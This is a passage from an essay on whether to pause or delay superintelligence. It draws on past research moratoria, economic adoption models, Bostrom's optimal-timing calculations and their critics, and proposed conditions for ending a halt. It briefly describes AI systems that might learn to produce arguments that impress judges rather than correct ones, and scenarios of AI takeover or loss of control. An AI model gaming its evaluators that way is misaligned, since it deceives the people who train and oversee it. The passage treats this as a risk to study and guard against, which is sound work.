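Nobody has tried a long reflection, but scientists and governments have held back technologies for shorter periods while they settled values and rules.

Lord Hunt cited the Warnock committee in the House of Lords. The British government appointed it in 1982, four years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born, and it reported in 1984. Its members never agreed on the moral status of a human embryo, and three of the sixteen opposed all research on embryos. The majority chose a fourteen-day limit for such research, partly because a structure called the primitive streak appears at about that time, after which an embryo can no longer normally split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990. In the meantime, research continued under licences from a voluntary body.

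Over eight years, Britain learned how to write a clear rule that people could follow without agreeing on the ethics behind it. This is more encouraging about governance than about values. But scientists obeyed the rule partly because they couldn't keep embryos alive long enough to break it. In 2016, two teams first kept human embryos alive for about thirteen days, and they stopped there. The rule had restricted almost no research for three decades, whereas AI companies would give up enormous profits from the first day of a halt.

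The second case did involve a halt. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the danger, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

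The halt lasted about seven months, and scientists seem to have respected it. It gave them time to design precautions, but they learned how safe most of the work was only after they resumed it. The American authorities started relaxing their rules within a few years. Scientists were less disciplined once there was something to win. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used material the authorities had not yet approved, and later destroyed the results.

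Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons and changes to human genes off the agenda. Around that time the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to use the new genetics in weapons. The case suggests that researchers who know one another can quickly agree on safety procedures. It is much weaker evidence that a voluntary halt would restrain a government seeking a military advantage, or that seven months is enough to settle a moral question.

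In the third case, scientists tried to settle the moral question too. By 2015 a cheap gene-editing tool called CRISPR had made it realistic to make changes to embryos that their descendants would inherit. At a summit in Washington that December, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until the risks were understood and there was broad agreement in society. Less than three years later a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A third edited child followed, and a Chinese court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison.

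Scientists called for a formal global moratorium in 2019, and several professional bodies asked for a ten-year one in 2025. By then researchers had learned a good deal about the risks from laboratory work, including that editing an embryo can destroy large parts of a chromosome. But ten years of discussion had not come close to producing the broad agreement the summit asked for. This is the most discouraging of the three cases for premise 5, because the wait brought much more progress on technical questions than on moral ones. One man also broke the halt with a fairly small team. His experiment affected three children, and the world could condemn it and carry on. That might not be possible if someone broke a halt on superintelligence.

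### Learning by waiting and learning by using

The Asilomar scientists faced a version of the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but nobody knows its effects then. Once the effects are clear, so many people and industries depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923, and by the time researchers had strong evidence that it harmed children's brains, millions of engines ran on leaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

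Superintelligence could make the dilemma worse, because people might lose the power to steer altogether. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of a similar "evidence dilemma". Waiting to prepare for very rapid AI progress until it is certain to happen is like trying to buy home insurance after smoke has started coming under the kitchen door.

Two economic models lead to opposite advice. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. If it is disastrous, the disaster strikes at a random time, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. If that probability starts at 20%, and a coming disaster strikes at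 a rate of 5% a year, the probability falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and to 2% after fifty.

An industry should adopt the new technology only if

extra output now > *m* × *a* × *k* × *L*.

Here *m* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *a* is the yearly rate at which it would strike, *k* is the chance that the industry can't switch back, and *L* is the total future loss if it can't. Suppose the new technology produces 50% more than the old one, *a* is 5%, *k* is 50%, and the damage after a disaster would be twice the new technology's output. If future losses are discounted at 4% a year, and the old technology improves by 1% a year and the new one by 2%, *L* is about 108 years of the industry's present output. The industry should adopt the new technology once *m* is below about 18%.

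If the new technology improves by 3% a year instead, *L* rises to about 183 years of output and the industry should wait until *m* is below 11%. Faster improvement calls for more patience in this model because a more capable technology also does more damage, and because a short delay matters less when the later benefits will be so large. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as people become confident that no disaster is coming. They would also keep the technology out of the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk is low.

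In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes one assumption: people discover harm only through use, and more use makes discovery more likely. Fisher and Hanemann called this dependent learning. Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative "lab learning", because in it people learn just as fast if nobody uses the technology.

A small version of Gans's model, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. In each of two periods, full use of a technology is worth 1 if it is harmless and −2 if it is harmful, and there is a 35% chance that it is harmful. If people learn only from use, full use in the first period is certain to reveal any harm, and half-scale use has a 50% chance of revealing it. If they learn in the laboratory, they have a 50% chance of discovering any harm, however much they use the technology. In the second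 period, they use it fully if that now looks worthwhile. If they can't reduce their use, they must use it at least as much in the second period as in the first.

| How people learn, and whether they can stop | Full use at once | Half-scale use first | Hold back first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only from use; they can stop | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Only from use; they can't stop | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| In the laboratory; they can't stop | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

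Holding back is the best choice only in the last row. In the other rows, people who hold back learn nothing during the first period, so they never use the technology. When people can stop, full use is best even though it loses 0.05 on average in the first period, because what they learn is worth more than that.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that, before a technology is widespread, people can often recognise how others might misuse it. Gans focuses on harms such as misinformation and job losses, which he compares with the internet's, and treats catastrophic risk as mostly a separate worry about more general AI. For the harms he considers, he is probably right that a regulator learns a lot from real use. A city can withdraw a chatbot if it gives bad advice about housing benefits.

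Superintelligence is more like the cases where people can't stop. Whether it belongs in the second or third row depends on how much people can learn about controlling and governing it from weaker systems and from experiments with institutions. Even if it belongs in the second row, using a superintelligence at half scale may be impossible, since a single system might make a mistake permanent.

Neither model gives a reason to expect people to learn anything from a ban alone. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without a disaster are evidence of safety because the timing of a disaster doesn't depend on what people do. But if a ban stops everyone from building superintelligence, it will cause no disaster during those years, whether or not it is safe. People would have to use the time to learn, so Gans suggests pairing any delay with policies that ensure they do.

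### Asking AI for the answers

If learning is the bottleneck, AI might be the best way to speed it up. In February 2026, MacAskill and his interviewer, Wiblin, were already discussing how useful ChatGPT was for analytic philosophy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. The most optimistic version of this idea is that engineers should make a superintelligence obedient and then ask it to solve everything else.

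MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems until later. If AI will soon search for new drugs far faster than chemists can, it makes little sense to hire many more chemists now. But they list several kinds of problem that can't wait for a superintelligence:

- *Problems that arrive first.* A group could seize power with AI of only moderate ability. A later superintelligence wouldn't restore the balance, because that group would control it.
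- *Rules that set precedents.* Governments are already making rules for autonomous weapons. The main treaty on outer space has hardly changed in nearly sixty years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements about space by around 2027.
- *Changes that take years.* Treaties take a long time to negotiate, politicians serve fixed terms, and leaders need time to learn enough to judge the advice they get.
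- *Bargains that depend on uncertainty.* America and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having them all. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

The last item is especially relevant to governance. A fair agreement about power may be possible only while nobody knows who will have it, and no amount of intelligence can restore that uncertainty once it is gone. This strengthens the case for doing political work before a superintelligence exists, and for having more time to do it.

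A delay doesn't necessarily help. MacAskill and Moorhouse want useful AI advice to arrive earlier, so that people have it when they face the hardest decisions. They also suggest starting the acceleration sooner as one way to avoid dangerously fast progress. If researchers found more of the possible software improvements now, fewer would be left to cause a sudden jump later. This could make the jump slower, but people would have less time to prepare before the acceleration began.

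The plan also depends on whether AI can do good philosophy. On Forethought's podcast in June 2026, Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether people must understand philosophical reasoning itself before they can trust an AI's answers, and whether the wisdom of leading AI systems is bound to lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

One reason to expect such a lag is that nobody has an answer key for ethics. In other fields, developers can train a system on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward it millions of times for being right. Dai worries that for ethics people would have to rely on human judgement, and that a system might more easily learn to produce arguments that impress the judges than correct ones. A company could then mistake a very persuasive system for a great philosopher.

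The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* while visiting Forethought, is more hopeful. The blogger agrees that the main difficulty is that people generally can't verify philosophical answers, but concludes that AI has a reasonable chance of doing good philosophy anyway, though this is far from guaranteed. One reason for hope is that people can check parts of an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is true. They can notice a contradiction or a hidden assumption, and a system good at finding these would already be useful.

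Researchers could also train a system only on texts written before 1750 and see whether it worked out that slavery was wrong. If it did, that would be some evidence that it could find moral errors its sources took for granted. But the researchers would be judging its answers by the standards of their own time, so the test couldn't show whether the system would correct present-day moral errors.

Another Forethought podcast episode raised the possibility that selecting against answers that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. A trainer in 1800 would surely have penalised a system that defended sex between men. Today's trainers would probably penalise some views that people will accept in 2200, along with many that really are crazy, and they can't yet tell which is which.

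AI may be more helpful with governance, where people can check more of the answers. A system could predict whether a new voting rule will reduce corruption, and people would know how much to trust it after checking a few hundred such predictions. It could also search for ways around a proposed set of safeguards before anyone relied on them. Predictions about how people would behave once they had a superintelligence would be much harder to test.

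### Pausing now or at human level

Some people who want a pause would therefore delay it until AI reaches about human level. They think AI will not be catastrophically dangerous before then, and that human-level systems could do much of the research during the pause. MacAskill also prefers a pause at that stage.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that waiting for the best moment to pause could mean missing the chance. He defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such systems would be worth so much money that companies would lobby fiercely against a pause. They would also speed up AI research, probably helping capabilities more than safety because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person in a garage could do work that once took a team of experts, a pause would be much harder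 to enforce. Society might also have changed so much by then that plans made today would no longer fit.

Whether to pause now or after reaching human-level AI depends partly on how much faster people would learn with AI's help. Suppose either pause would last ten years, and human-level AI would double the speed of useful research, so the later pause would produce twenty years' worth at today's pace. If governments have a 30% chance of agreeing to a pause now but only a 10% chance later, the early pause would produce three years' worth of research on average and the later one two. If AI tripled the speed of research, the two would be equal. But AI might advance technical skill much more than wisdom, for example by speeding up engineering tenfold while hardly helping with ethics.

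Dickens could be wrong about the politics. He notes that the public already dislikes AI, and that if AI starts taking jobs, voters may demand a pause that governments would refuse today. He hopes this will happen, but wouldn't wait for it. He points out that by the time governments are ready for a pause "as soon as possible", AI may have reached human level. A treaty that took three years to negotiate might come too late for the early pause he wants.

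## What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, mostly from disease and old age. If a superintelligence could have saved them, a ten-year halt would mean more than 600 million preventable deaths. Premise 6 is that the harm from waiting is tolerable. That depends on how much better a later launch would be, and on whether people who might live in the distant future count as much as those who would die during the wait. Bostrom made the classic argument for accepting very long delays and, more recently, the most detailed argument against them.

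### Why a very long delay can be worth it

On the impersonal view, delay seems disastrous at first. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

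But Bostrom concluded, as he would again in 2013, that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts just one billion years and each year is equally valuable, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total value. An extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth, as much as a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's own estimate is that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a thirty-year halt would be worth it if it cut the risk by just three millionths of a percentage point.

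Strict utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, can accept this argument, and so can people who value friendship or beauty for their own sake, as long as they think that more good lives are better and that it hardly matters when people live. Someone who discounts the future by 3% a year should reject it, because everything more than a century away would then make up only about 5% of the future's total value.

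The argument also depends on the delay lowering the overall risk. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers together had a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, and a superintelligence would remove them, a thirty-year halt would add about 3 percentage points of risk, which matters as much as 30 million years of lost time. So waiting can do serious harm even on the impersonal view, but nearly all of that harm comes from exposure to other catastrophes.

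Bostrom noted in 2003 that the person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. On that view, extinction is bad because each person alive would lose about 40 years of life, a harm comparable to that of poverty and disease. People alive now might also have a small chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, so they would have to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. Bostrom worked out that balance in 2026.

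### Surgery for a fatal condition

Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom (2026) replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The patient might die in surgery, but without it the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up.

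His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. The average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

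(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is that chance after a successful launch. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years make *m*₀ 1/40 and *m*₁ 1/1,400. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives without improving their quality of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

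In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up and leaves out many things that matter. He does not call a 97% risk acceptable. The model also compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, while most people who want to wait intend to launch it eventually.

### How long to wait

His next model lets safety research reduce the risk over time. If the risk starts at *p* and shrinks at a steady rate *r*, the wait that maximises life expectancy is

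(1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The table gives some of his results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

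The best delay is usually a few years at most. When research progresses quickly, the risk soon becomes small. When it progresses very slowly, waiting achieves little, and people might as well launch while they are still alive to benefit. A long wait makes sense only if the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

These results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait in the table is zero. If people discount future years by 3%, the best wait becomes 29 years, because distant centuries then count for little compared with the decades they already expect to live. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best wait is zero again.

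The best time to launch can still be dangerous. In one version of Bostrom's model, where each extra year of life is worth a little less than the last, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year justifies waiting about eight years. The risk at launch is then still about 21%, far above the 1% used as an acceptable level in earlier examples. Bostrom can therefore agree that no builder could create superintelligence safely and still deny that humanity should wait until one can.

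People of different ages should also want different launch dates. In the same formula, with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait is about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost thirteen years for someone with sixty. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. The view that people who reach seventy have already had a full life would favour a later launch, though he suspects it appeals mainly because old age is now so often miserable.

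### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Because safety research might not progress at a steady rate, Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until someone has a deployable system, and the second is a deliberate pause before they deploy it widely. He expects a burst of safety progress early in the second phase, because researchers could study the system itself and use its abilities in their work.

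In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% for the next year, which roughly halves it in 1.3 years. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, depending on the scenario, and by 2% a year after that. If the system were ready today with a 50% risk, and the five-year rate were 5%, the best pause would be 1.3 years, and the builder would launch at a risk of about 26%.

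If research before the system exists is slow, it can also be worth reaching the second phase sooner and then pausing, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, builders are five years from having a deployable system, and the initial risk is again 50%. If they could skip those five years, their best plan would be to do so, then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than by default.

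Bostrom also considers tests during the pause. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system with a 10% risk has a 59% chance of passing five tests in a row, and one with a 20% risk still has a 33% chance. Tests let builders launch early after good results and wait after bad ones, but Bostrom says they are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

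This strategy suits the control question better than it suits the other two, because there is little reason to think that having the finished system would make people better at sharing power. Timing is also a problem. Bostrom says the leading company is only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone for 16 months would probably lose its lead.

### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to stop when it mattered. If campaigners failed and no disaster followed, the public might ignore later warnings. Bad rules could occupy safety staff with paperwork without improving safety.

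Less careful countries might ignore a pause or cheat on it. If the pause exempted national security work, research could also move into the armed forces, where the public would see less of it and officers might use it to seize power.

A pause could also make the eventual launch of superintelligence more dangerous. If companies stopped training new systems but kept improving chips and algorithms, the first to resume could make a sudden leap in capability, and society would have had no experience with the systems in between. Meanwhile, people would still face the dangers of existing AI, perhaps in a recession that made them more hostile to one another.

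Finally, a pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the launch date arrives, people may prefer to wait a little longer, and again at the next one. Repeated delay can happen even if everyone's preferences are consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may sensibly choose to wait a few decades, and then their successors will do the same.

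He thinks the risks depend on the kind of pause. A leading company can pause without any new authority, but its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more bureaucracy and a greater danger of military control. A worldwide ban leaves fewer places for reckless work, but is the most likely to become permanent or to need oppressive enforcement. He sees more promise in a short-term agreement between America and China to stop large training runs, with inspectors checking that the main data centres are idle.

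These are good reasons to design a pause carefully. But Bostrom gives no probabilities for the dangers, and some of them make others less likely. A pause that everyone evades, for example, is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban. He also says a failed campaign could do some good, such as bringing more money to safety research.

### What the life-years leave out

Häggström was shocked that Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to make people care about the distant future, now considered only those alive today. He also objects that the paper measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He expects that an ordinary person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would sooner answer with an obscenity than agree to even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to accept a 95% chance that everyone dies in order to give people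 very long lives, and he can't support that.

Häggström doesn't cite a survey for that guess, and people may care less about extinction than he thinks. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Another replies that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead. Both could be right, because people can care about future generations but care more about themselves.

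Even a little concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. One commenter reran Bostrom's model with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then eight months, which gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live 1,008 years, while the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. This is one of the most useful replies to Bostrom because someone can accept his whole model and still reach a much more cautious answer.

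Another commenter applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical alchemist in 1500 whose elixir had a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years of life and a 96% chance of killing everyone. People who cared only about their own life expectancy should have wanted him to release it. If he had, probably nobody born since would have existed, but on a strict person-affecting view that would not have been a loss to anyone.

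Bostrom's figures are also averages, which can obscure who benefits. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the treatment, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the greatest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about 0.001%. Bostrom assumes in his models that everyone would share the benefits, but whether they would is a large part of the governance question.

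Bostrom's condition also leaves out fates worse than death, because both its quality weights have to be positive. A commenter fears one such fate, in which powerful people use obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose there is no risk of extinction but some chance that people will spend 1,400 years in misery. If a year of misery is as bad as an ordinary year is good, launching is still better than never launching unless the chance of misery is above about 49%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 9%. The objection therefore holds only if tyranny is likely or would be extremely cruel, and both are possible if nobody can hold the builder to account.

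### Longer lives without superintelligence

A commenter called DaystarEld objects that Bostrom analyses safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely doctors are to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does accept that this would matter. He says that if people became confident that the rate of ageing would soon fall by 90%, they could wait fifty years and lose less than they would by waiting ten years today. He also tries a version in which the death rate drops sharply once a system is ready, and finds that the best pause gets longer, but not dramatically.

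DaystarEld seems right that the probability belongs in the main calculation. Bostrom replies to other commenters that progress on ageing has been slow and new treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world. Those are fair reasons to expect few lives saved in the next ten years, but weaker reasons to expect few in the next forty, the period that matters to a typical person in his model.

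Other commenters say there are options besides building a superintelligence or staying as we are. Narrower AI tools could help people find cures, reason better and cooperate, and each improvement could make them less likely to take a foolish gamble. Some would instead fund efforts to raise human intelligence. Nobody knows how much these alternatives could achieve, but they reduce the harm of waiting only if a halt allows them. A halt that also stopped medical AI would do much more harm.

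Some point to cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It is unlikely to work, but someone who would accept a large risk of death for a small chance of a very long life could try it without endangering anyone else. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods preserve enough of the brain, but notes that hardly anyone signs up.

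### How far Bostrom's argument goes

Bostrom considers only existing people and leaves out subjects he calls "arcane", including the moral status of digital minds. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He also says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may deserve some weight alongside others.

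Häggström calls this a form of deniability, since Bostrom can disown the reckless conclusions whenever anyone challenges them. Kulveit, lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, predicted in the discussion that people would quote Bostrom's paper as general support for going faster, and Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, introduced the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, with the line "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

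Critics can reasonably blame Bostrom for some of this. He says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, but it fits only if you already think the patient's own survival is what matters. A patient also decides for himself, and a failed operation doesn't kill his children. Still, working out what one moral view implies is a normal part of philosophy, and Bostrom did the same for the impersonal view in 2003.

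### How the moral view sets the date

A simpler model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites, makes it easy to compare the two views. Only the chance of reaching a good launch counts. While people wait, they face a background danger of *h* a year, and the risk of the launch itself shrinks at a rate of *k* a year. Waiting a little longer helps as long as the fall in launch risk is worth more than the extra exposure to background danger. The two balance when the launch risk has fallen to

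*h* / (*h* + *k*).

For a typical living person, *h* is the ordinary death rate of 2.5% a year. For humanity as a whole, it is the annual chance that some other disaster destroys civilisation, which nobody knows but which might be 0.1%. If *k* is 10%, the person should want a launch once the risk falls to 20%, while someone concerned only with humanity's survival should wait until it falls to about 1%.

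| Launch risk today | Best wait for a typical living person | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | None | 30 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 39 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 44 years |

In the third row, the two views differ by thirty years even though they share every assumption about the technology, so better engineering estimates can't settle the disagreement. Waiting 39 years instead of 9 raises humanity's chance of reaching a good launch from 79% to 95%. But it lowers a typical living person's chance from 64% to 37%, because most people alive today would be dead by then. At present death rates, nearly two billion people would die during the extra thirty years.

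A government may have its own reasons to hurry. If it fears a 1% chance each year that an enemy will destroy it, the same formula implies that it should accept a launch risk of about 9%, compared with 1% for humanity as a whole. A sufficiently frightened government could therefore reason correctly about its own survival and still take a risk that is too high for humanity.

Medical progress brings the two views closer. If doctors halved the ordinary death rate, the person in the third row should wait 15 years instead of 9 and launch at a risk of 11%. People who want a long halt therefore have a strong reason to support research on ageing.

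### Whether the case for delay is really utilitarian

Some utilitarians doubt that the impersonal argument supports delaying AI at all. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the universe empty, but AI systems that killed or replaced humanity might go on to settle the galaxy. A utilitarian is supposed to count well-being equally whoever has it, so if those systems were conscious and happy, most of the value of the future could survive. In 2003 Bostrom himself defined an existential risk as a threat to intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to its potential, and these AI systems would be such life.

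According to this argument, the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species, or for human values, that utilitarianism doesn't justify. Without that preference, delay would no longer save an astronomical amount of value. The only remaining consideration would be the interests of people alive today, which often favour speed.

A defender of delay can reply that the AI systems might have no experiences, or might fill the galaxy with something worthless. The critics answer that the systems might just as well create more happiness than humans would, and that nobody has shown which is more likely. But the impersonal argument for delay holds even without much certainty. If an AI civilisation would on average be worth half as much as a human one, cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 5 million years. The critics' objection works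 only if that average is almost equal to the human one, or higher, and they can't establish this just by pointing out that nobody knows which outcome is more likely.

The argument also applies only to a loss of control. If a builder keeps control and makes a cruel or mediocre regime permanent, no happy AI civilisation takes humanity's place, and a utilitarian has good reason to regret the outcome. Utilitarians can therefore more easily defend waiting until people understand values and governance than waiting until people can control AI.

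Showing that a view isn't utilitarian doesn't refute it. Parents usually wouldn't accept the death of their children if equally happy strangers replaced them. Someone can want humanity to survive for similar reasons, but should then admit that they are relying on an attachment to humanity as well as on the number of future lives.

### What better understanding would be worth

In all these models, a successful launch at a given level of technology is equally good no matter how much people have learned about values and governance. This leaves out the main benefit claimed in premise 5. An extension of Binder's model, which neither he nor Bostrom proposes, uses invented numbers to illustrate how much that benefit could matter.

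Suppose that better understanding raises the worth of a successful launch by *g* a year. If there were no launch risk at all, waiting another year would gain *g* and lose *h* to background danger. Waiting therefore pays whenever *g* is greater than *h*, even if engineers have made the launch perfectly safe. If *g* is smaller than *h*, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(*h* − *g*) / (*h* − *g* + *k*).

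If fifty years of work on values and institutions would double the worth of a successful launch, *g* is about 1.4% a year. That far exceeds the assumed 0.1% danger to civilisation, so on the impersonal view humanity should keep waiting. It is less than the 2.5% death rate, so a typical living person should still want a launch eventually. But with a starting risk of 50%, that person should wait about 16 years instead of 9, and launch at a risk of 10% instead of 20%.

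This wouldn't justify waiting forever, because people would presumably make the easiest discoveries first. If *g* started at 1.4% and halved every twenty years, it would drop below 0.1% after about 76 years. Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term future should then launch, provided the launch risk was also small enough.

*g* includes only learning that has to happen before the launch, so the extension supports waiting mainly where a launch would make mistakes permanent. If a halt made institutions worse, *g* would be negative and the best launch date would be earlier. The slow moral debate about editing embryos suggests that people could easily learn nothing useful during a halt, in which case *g* would be zero and the best date would be the same as in Binder's original model.

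## How much understanding would be enough, and who would judge

When Binder's model includes moral and political learning, it implies that superintelligence should be launched once the danger of waiting another year outweighs the value of what would be learned. No official could apply that rule, because nobody can measure either quantity. A real moratorium needs a condition that people can check and someone with the authority to decide whether it has been met.

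The table compares five kinds of stopping point.

| What ends the wait | Can anyone meet it? | Who could certify it? | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk falls below a set figure | On paper, though nobody can measure the risk of a first launch | Regulators or outside auditors | Control |
| Scientists broadly agree that a launch is safe | Perhaps, for control | An academy or expert panel | Control |
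| The public agrees to a launch | Yes | Election officials | One part of governance |
| Institutions show that they can reverse decisions | Partly, using weaker systems | Courts, inspectors and the press | Governance |
| Nothing, because the ban is permanent | There is nothing to meet | Nobody | Nothing |

Engineers can check whether a system obeys, and voters can accept or reject its launch, but nobody knows how to test directly whether humanity understands values well enough to decide what a superintelligence should be for.

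### A ceiling on risk

Regulators already set numerical limits for other dangers. The American nuclear regulator aims for less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years of operation. Engineers estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and they can check their estimates against actual accidents. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima together had five core meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American target.

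A first superintelligence would have no such record. An engineer would need to see about 300 independent launches without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance of one was below 1%. Applying a risk ceiling would therefore depend on expert opinion, and experts disagree. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as permanently losing control.

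Somebody would also have to combine the estimates. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 50%. The median is 0.1%, well below a 1% ceiling, but the mean is about 5%. A government eager to launch could choose the median and present the result as scientific.

A ceiling on the risk of disaster would in principle cover failures of values and governance too, since a disaster counts whatever its cause. But auditors would have much more evidence about how a system behaves in tests than about how a president will behave in ten years.

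*Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a draft bill that legally defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and gives independent verification organisations a role. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, these auditors would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, as well as whether it follows its own rules. The draft gave them no power to enforce their advice, but an aide said the bill would require companies to follow it.

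That would be much better than letting companies certify themselves, but a lot would depend on who paid the auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

### The two conditions in the 2025 Statement

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, with signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and the public strongly supports going ahead.

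The scientific condition is mainly about control, although a generous reader could take "safely" to include protection against people who misuse an obedient system. Even on that reading, agreement among AI researchers would be poor evidence that a constitution could restrain a system's owner, though it would be good evidence that the system obeys that owner. Neither condition mentions values, so scientists could honestly certify a machine that would perfectly carry out any instruction, including one to make the moral opinions of 2025 permanent.

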